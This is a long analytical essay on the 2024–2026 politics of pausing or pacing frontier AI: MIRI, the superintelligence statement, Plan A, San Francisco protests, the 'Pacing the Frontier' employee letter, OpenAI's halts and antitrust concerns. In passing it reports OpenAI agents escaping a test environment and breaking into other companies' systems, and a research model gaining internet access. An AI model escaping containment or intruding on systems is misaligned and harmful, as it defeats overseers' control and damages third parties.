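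In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) gave two main reasons for putting policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended as MIRI's chief executive, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their p(doom). Bourgon did not mention any company breaking a promise.

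MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If they wouldn't, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. The argument therefore depends heavily on MIRI's pessimism about alignment research, which many safety researchers don't share.

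Lisa Thiergart of MIRI didn't share the conclusion either. In a footnote to Bourgon's post, Thiergart argued that MIRI was better at research than at public persuasion. Thiergart thought that regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers at the companies needed stronger technical evidence more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years.

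MIRI has endorsed a halt and campaigned for one. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called communication and policy the organisation's "new top priority" and referred to stopping frontier AI development "for a very long time". Soares and Yudkowsky published their book the next year. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, and a month later Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at a street protest, as Transformer reported.

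Even so, MIRI does not want people to give up on advanced AI for good. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should find ways to become more intelligent before attempting alignment. Few of the people who marched with Soares probably had this plan in mind.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was much shorter than its 2023 letter. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive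 tasks. It doesn't specify who would impose the ban, or how anyone would measure scientific agreement or public support.

The statement had 32,214 signatures when Zvi wrote about it that month in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

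Some of them did not want a pause at the time. Zvi had refused to sign the 2023 letter but was glad it existed. Zvi came to regret even that, because opponents spent years using the letter to claim that anyone worried about AI wanted an immediate pause. Zvi signed the new statement, reading it narrowly to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions, while companies could keep building ordinary AI. Soares would have worded the statement differently but signed to avoid quarrelling over small differences. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, called it basically common sense and said that turning it into a policy would take much more work.

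How soon the ban would affect anyone depends on when superintelligence becomes possible. Zvi pointed out that the loudest opponents didn't expect it within a few years, so by their own reckoning a reasonable version of the ban would change little until then. But signatories who think the next generation of models might be superintelligent have endorsed something close to an immediate halt.

The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any law implementing the statement would be much less pleasant to sign. Ball feared that enforcing such a law would need a global body with enormous power, and couldn't see how safety research would proceed if developers had to prove a system safe before building it. But Ball said a simple call never to build superintelligence would have drawn no complaint. Kokotajlo replied that the conditions for lifting the ban were probably meant to win over people like Ball.

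An OpenAI employee, commenting on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, objected that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how working towards it differs from developing AI in general, and feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. A signatory of the 2023 extinction statement would happily have signed the new one if it had ended after the condition about scientific consensus. They disliked the second condition because many good policies had been unpopular at first, and they didn't want a poll to settle a critical decision.

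### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, used the statement to divide the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", while Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. People in Camp A typically argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first.

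People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Tegmark invited the chief executive of every American frontier company to sign the new statement, and none did. He did not claim that a person's employer determines their camp. Someone at a leading company had told him they would sign if they didn't fear for their career, and he offered to hold employees' signatures until a chosen number of colleagues had also agreed to sign. The OpenAI employee who rejected the statement didn't think anyone there would suffer for signing, since colleagues who had publicly supported SB 1047 apparently hadn't.

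Tegmark also associated Camp A with voluntary promises and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines. This part of his scheme is weak, because current and former employees of the companies in the race had publicly supported SB 1047, which would have set binding rules.

Several readers could not find themselves in either camp. One was annoyed that Tegmark seemed not to understand a position they considered straightforward:

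- governments should try hard for global coordination
- researchers should also prepare for a world in which it fails
- a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop by itself

This middle position is close to what Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano argued in 2023. Someone who holds it would welcome a global pause but reject a unilateral one, so asking whether they are for or against racing ignores what matters to them, which is whether the pause is global. Another reader wanted to continue towards superintelligence but spend a larger share of the money on safety.

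Others objected mainly to the word "side". A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* agreed that people were advocating incompatible strategies but denied that this made them two groups. The commenter thought that none of these people understood the situation well, and that they might still change their minds unless someone taught them to see themselves as a faction. A defender of Tegmark replied that the division already existed. The defender argued that the phrase "AI safety" had covered both people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who did not, and that calling the second position nuanced made it sound harmless.

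*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, divides the work rather than the people into two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can work on Plan 2 and still sign a statement in favour of Plan 1. The writer thought that far more money was going to Plan 2, so even people with more hope in Plan 2 might do more good by giving extra money to Plan 1. A commenter replied that the plans conflict to some extent, because people who expect alignment to succeed and aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to go faster.

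I think the two plans describe the community better than the two camps do, though they leave out timing. The writer asked critics to compare stopping the race with no coordination, and ruled out comparing it with an agreement made later, when stronger AI could help with safety. People who favour a conditional pause have that later agreement in mind.

### Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo led the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026)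 that this meant "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check the companies' work.

Axios described the plan as a call to slow everything down, while Semafor described it as a temporary pause in frontier research. "Pacing" is more accurate, since under the plan the economy grows very fast and AI keeps improving for more than a decade. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. He signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, but the policy he has campaigned for in most detail is not a halt.

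In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's six named authors, liked the idea of a pause covering chips but doubted that anyone could achieve it. For him, Plan A seems to be an attempt to work out how to achieve one rather than a change of mind.

The discussion on LessWrong was largely among people who already wanted AI slowed down. One of them complained that Plan A controls data centres but lets ideas circulate, so a researcher might still publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. This critic preferred dissolving the companies and making AI research illegal, and estimated a 98% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control if research continued much as before. A member of the project replied that the plan does try to slow the discovery of algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge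 whether AI was safe. Another commenter warned that if secrecy meant only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

The document also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which aims to delay superintelligence by decades. The same member of the project said Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Someone at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had spent many months working on Plan A and admired it, but did not think it was the best plan they had seen. The people who produced the proposal evidently also disagree about how far to slow AI.

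Kokotajlo admitted to Axios that governments would probably not listen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, one of his justifications for publishing the plan anyway was that voters could use it as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes something else, they can ask whether it would lead to a future at least as good.

### Who came to the marches

Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, organised the largest protests of 2026 under the name Stop the AI Race. He had taken part in the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that trains people to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

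His first march of the year, on 21 March, went from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. On their event page (Stop The AI Race), the organisers asked every chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, quoted Trazzi as hoping that such a promise would be enforceable once everyone had made it.

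Soares and Holly Elmore spoke, as did Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, and David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the campaign group Evitable. Krueger attacked "the lie of AI inevitability".

Krueger's *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* contains the most useful evidence about who attended. Most marchers seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone, yet most had not come to earlier protests by groups such as PauseAI. Krueger guessed that they came to this one because of its timing and branding. Nearly everyone was there because they knew someone else who was going, and one reader said they came partly because they saw Krueger's name among the speakers. This suggests that some people who had avoided PauseAI's events did not object to protest itself.

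On 11 July, marchers walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). Trazzi had announced a coalition of 13 groups. Scott Alexander publicised the march in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*, telling readers to expect a crowd "about half from our conspiracy" and half from groups opposed to data centres. If he was right about the split, roughly a hundred people from AI safety and neighbouring circles attended, in the region where the largest number of them live.

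Two smaller protests followed. Stop the AI Race held a rally on 17 September, days after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had both called for governments to help pace AI. Torrez (2026) covered it for local television in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for its national walkout on 20 October, including Evitable and Stop the AI Race but not PauseAI, PauseAI US, MIRI, ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses.

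The counts for San Francisco vary with who was counting.

| Date in 2026 | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | "Dozens" | Campbell |
| 21 March | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| 21 March | About 150 | Krueger |
| 21 March | 189 | Stop The AI Race |
| 11 July | "Hundreds" | Hunter |
| 17 September | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | About two dozen | KQED |

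The figure of 189 comes from an events site and probably includes people who registered but stayed at home. Someone who surveyed 25 marchers after the July protest said they were about 12.5% of the total, which implies a crowd of 200, the number Trazzi had predicted. Turnout fell after July, but the September and October protests were on weekdays and Trazzi organised the September one at a few days' notice, so the fall doesn't show that support was shrinking.

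### Company employees at the marches

In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, Ronak Mehta appealed to AI company staff. Mehta argued that they would not really be marching against their employers, because the companies had hinted at the same demand without committing to it. Employees, unlike nurses and artists, could also tell the public that they were building this technology and still wanted it slowed down. Mehta conceded that someone might photograph them, that Californian protections for workers' political activity might not cover everyone, and that they would probably hear people shouting "Quit Your Job". Mehta suggested that nervous employees could agree to come only if ten colleagues did.

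No organiser appears to have published a count of the AI company employees who attended. The best-known speakers worked for non-profits and universities, so the marches are much better evidence about AI safety researchers outside the companies than about the companies' own staff.

### What signatories and marchers agreed on

The people who signed, campaigned or marched were supporting proposals that would stop different things and end on different conditions.

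| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Progress towards AI smarter than people, worldwide | When people understand such systems far better and can keep them from reckless or malicious users |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Stop The AI Race, March 2026 | Frontier development, once every lab has agreed | The demand includes no condition |
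| Plan A, July 2026 | Nothing completely, but progress would be much slower | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| National walkout, October 2026 | AI development | When the public and Congress have set rules |

Congress could satisfy the walkout's organisers with rules on jobs and data centres, but Soares would consider those rules useless for preventing human extinction. MIRI, by contrast, advocates a halt that might last for decades.

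Some marchers chose a protest because of such details. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the conditional demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Yet by September, according to *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, the same organisers wanted San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city. That would be a unilateral pause, so someone who marched in July because the demand was not unilateral could reasonably have stayed at home. A commenter on Mehta's post was also happy to march for the conditional demand, despite rejecting many of the participating groups' values.

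Endorsements by organisations can be even less specific. The stated purpose of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is to keep humans in charge of AI, which hardly anyone would oppose. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and Evitable endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies.

Many people also gave only partial or qualified support. Bengio signed the superintelligence statement but, according to Maxime Fournes, keeps some distance from PauseAI. Alexander advertised a march although he worries about a pause that never ends. Joe Carlsmith supported the right kind of global ban but had not signed the statement when he joined Anthropic. Anton Leicht remained opposed to building a popular movement at all.

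Researchers who don't sign a statement may still agree with it. Ishual and others circulated a statement in favour of banning superintelligence among alignment researchers, mostly outside the leading companies. In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, they report that some researchers agreed with the statement but declined to sign. Some disliked an ambiguous term or preferred their own wording. Others didn't feel expert enough, didn't want the attention, or thought the field should save its political capital. One commenter blamed the method, since the organisers seemed to have written the statement before looking for signatories. The commenter suggested first asking researchers what they would be willing to sign. They recalled that the Center for AI Safety had spent a long time doing something similar before publishing its one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023.

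## The 2026 statement by AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to control the speed of AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement and OpenAI helped with the wording, whereas the employees who signed the 2024 letter on whistleblowing had been criticising their companies.

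### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a few sentences long. Its signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say governments and companies may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow all of them together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

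The signatories did not specify the tools, though any international deal would need a way for rivals to check that the others had slowed down. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interpreted "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers produce AI above a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. They also did not say what danger sign should trigger a slowdown, so they asked for less than supporters of a conditional pause do. A government could build everything they asked for without ever using it.

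Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this restraint helped explain why so many people signed. Zvi praised the drafters for separating preparation from action, for choosing "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", and for not spelling out the full danger. Employees could sign whether they thought a slowdown was premature or overdue.

### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,224 when Zvi wrote about it the next day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 on 30 July. The total had passed 1,290 by the time Notebookcheck published *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and the blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324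 on 2 August.

The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Ilya Sutskever, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had signed by 2 August. Zvi thought the only conspicuous absence was xAI, by then part of SpaceX. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the total.

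That evening Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi reprinted, divided each company's signatures by the number of employees it had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The LinkedIn figures are a weak basis for these percentages. People write their own profiles, so the figures include some who have left a company and miss employees without profiles. They also include recruiters and salespeople, who may have no view on automated research. If a third of Anthropic's listed staff did technical work and every signatory came from that third, 29% of the technical staff would have signed. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because a few recruiters and salespeople also signed.

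The headcount of 10,219 in the Google row is probably for Google DeepMind alone, since Google employs far more people, but the row's 199 signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. If only half of them worked at Google DeepMind, about 1% of its staff would have signed.

None of this is likely to change Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. For the two shares to be equal, LinkedIn would have to overstate OpenAI's staff about three times as much as Anthropic's. But the lead doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's employees were more worried, since a chief executive's signature makes it much safer for everyone else to sign.

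Both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement by 29 July. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said its research on AI improving itself pointed to the need for such tools. On the same day, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories were therefore putting much more pressure on the government than on their employers.

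### The signatories' reasons

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories (about 6%) published comments. The comments are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each opinion was.

Among the more cautious signatories, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he wanted governments, if they ever tried it, to have planned it beforehand rather than improvise in a crisis. Dawn Song of Meta called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous, but expected that automated research could make it so within a couple of years.

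Others wanted more than an option. David Clyde, who works on the early stages of model training at OpenAI, feared every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". An indefinite ban is the kind of measure Holly Elmore has in mind, though Carroll did not call for one immediately.

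Even the word "slow" had more than one meaning. Grace Atwood of Anthropic explained that slowing down meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. The comment describes a change of priorities, though an activist could read it as support for a slowdown.

Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, objected that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Nora Belrose had raised a similar fear in 2023 as a reason to oppose a pause, but Drago argued that people who wanted to avoid a bad pause mechanism should start designing a better one early.

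Several people who had been central to earlier disputes also signed. Joe Carlsmith pointed readers to his March essay, in which he supported putting significant effort into restraining AI but disagreed with advocates who wanted the safety community to all but abandon technical research. He also thought people might reasonably reject the restraints actually on offer even while a significant risk remained. Evan Hubinger signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

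In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) responded to suspicions that the signatories were advertising their products or seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. O'Callahan knew some of the other signatories and believed they were sincere. This is useful evidence about the employees' motives, but it doesn't settle why the companies endorsed the request.

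O'Callahan also thought China had as much interest in controlling AI as anyone else. Its leading companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. This safeguard is limited, because a company can publish one model while secretly training a stronger one. O'Callahan accepted that a deal would need proper verification, and thought the difficulty of designing it was a reason to start work on it.

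### Reactions from safety researchers and activists

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had spoken to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them. His description fits the statement's text and many of the comments, but Clyde, at least, wanted a slowdown soon. Elsewhere Wildeford called the statement almost "a call for help", because its signatories said competition was pushing them to move faster than they could control.

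David Krueger, who had spoken at the protest in March, guessed that many people signed out of a general unease that had several causes. He thought their worries about AI improving itself and about AI with the wrong goals were connected. He considered it "insane" to hand AI development to a system that wasn't clearly aligned.

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the most detailed criticism, going through the statement clause by clause. He considered it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He found the opening line, that a better future is "not guaranteed", a strange way to describe a technology that experts give anything from a 2% to a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge would close it.

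Soares also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, so readers might think of the first while signatories meant the second. He saw little use for security measures once AI was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Even so, he was glad the statement existed and thankful to the people who negotiated it.

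Zvi preferred Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have deterred many people from signing. Zvi had until recently opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available methods were poor and it was too early. After the security breach, Zvi thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt and fix severe alignment problems. Daniel Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic about the future, largely because of the statement.

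Two of Zvi's readers disagreed about whether the statement would have any effect. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that letters like this are very useful because they give officials cover to act. The other thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's staff did when they wanted Altman back, and that the US government was unlikely to give up control over a military technology. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. The signatories had not requested a pause, but his answer suggests that their careful wording had not reassured him.

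PauseAI spoke to company staff much less gently than the moderates. In August, PauseAI's *Into the endgame* asked employees to take a holiday and consider whether they were "accelerating the freefall of our species". But Fournes, its chief executive, had already listed "the capacity to pause" among the policies that a large movement could help win. PauseAI could therefore support the employees' request without dropping its own. StopAI does not appear to have published a response.

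Activists and these employees could both benefit from cooperating. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* suggested that safety researchers at the companies could write papers for PauseAI to show to politicians, but thought this would become impossible if activists threatened to put the same researchers on trial.

### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI stopped some of its work alone that year, although the signatories had written that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. By the end of July, Altman had said that the security breach forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to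 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

These were unilateral pauses in response to danger signs. They show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks without giving up the race, but they are poor evidence that it could stop for a year. This weakens the absolute claim that no company can stop alone. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the August announcement and the later halt, so its customers saw no general slowdown.

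OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's new safeguards, including a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is one of the technical tools that pacing would require, but an international agreement would also need a way for rivals and governments to confirm that the company had given the order and kept to it.

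### The antitrust dispute

Companies that compete with each other can break antitrust law by agreeing to limit what they produce. Two signatories raised this issue: Geoff Penington of OpenAI expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems, and Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination.

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon resigned two days later. By 14 September several chief executives were calling for a slowdown, while China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did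 not have to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement among competitors. The accusation is unproven, and it would fit the July statement badly because the signatories asked a government to develop tools, which is different from agreeing with a competitor to sell less.

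The conditional promises that marchers in San Francisco wanted from chief executives would be easier to attack on antitrust grounds, because matching promises look much more like an agreement among competitors. A government-imposed pause would avoid most of this problem. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Such guidance might make it legally safe for companies to share research on risks, but a joint halt would be harder to cover.

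### Whether the activists were right

The statement supports part of what activists had argued since 2023. Amodei, who had once presented a moratorium as an extreme position, now agreed in writing that companies face intense pressure not to slow down alone and that governments should prepare to help. Axios described company co-founders and chief scientists as taking up an idea that outsiders had once championed. But in 2023 Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky had also wanted governments to coordinate, while doubting that campaigning for an immediate pause was wise, so both sides of that argument can claim the statement as confirmation.

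The signatories' comments give more evidence that their minds were changed by AI progress than by protest. Alex Cloud of Anthropic said that a year earlier he wrote his own code with some help from Claude, whereas now he gives the model high-level instructions and it runs his experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stages of training there, said the models were doing more of the work each month and greatly speeding it up. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, still found the recent pace "a shock". Activists may have made a slowdown easier to discuss, but people who had watched their own jobs change this way had reason to worry without hearing from activists.

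The request is also weaker than PauseAI's. It could even replace a pause if politicians funded verification research and then considered the matter settled. But the statement helps with two of the five conditions that da Rui and Fournes list for an international pause: agreement among experts and leaders, and a ready-to-use technical and legal framework. PauseAI hopes to supply the other three, which are public support, political will in several major countries, and the ability to turn a crisis into action. On this account, the employees were doing work that PauseAI needed but mostly expected other organisations to do.

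PauseAI did not lower its demand afterwards. After Coxon's resignation, Fournes wrote that "we might actually win this thing" and urged supporters to drop everything for a few days and contact politicians and journalists. He wanted Britain to host a summit on a pause treaty and Donald Trump to negotiate one with Xi Jinping.

The companies are less certain to support the tools once governments propose them. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote on X that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. A company can have sound objections to a particular audit law,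 but it is hard to see how rivals could verify a slowdown without letting outsiders inspect their work.
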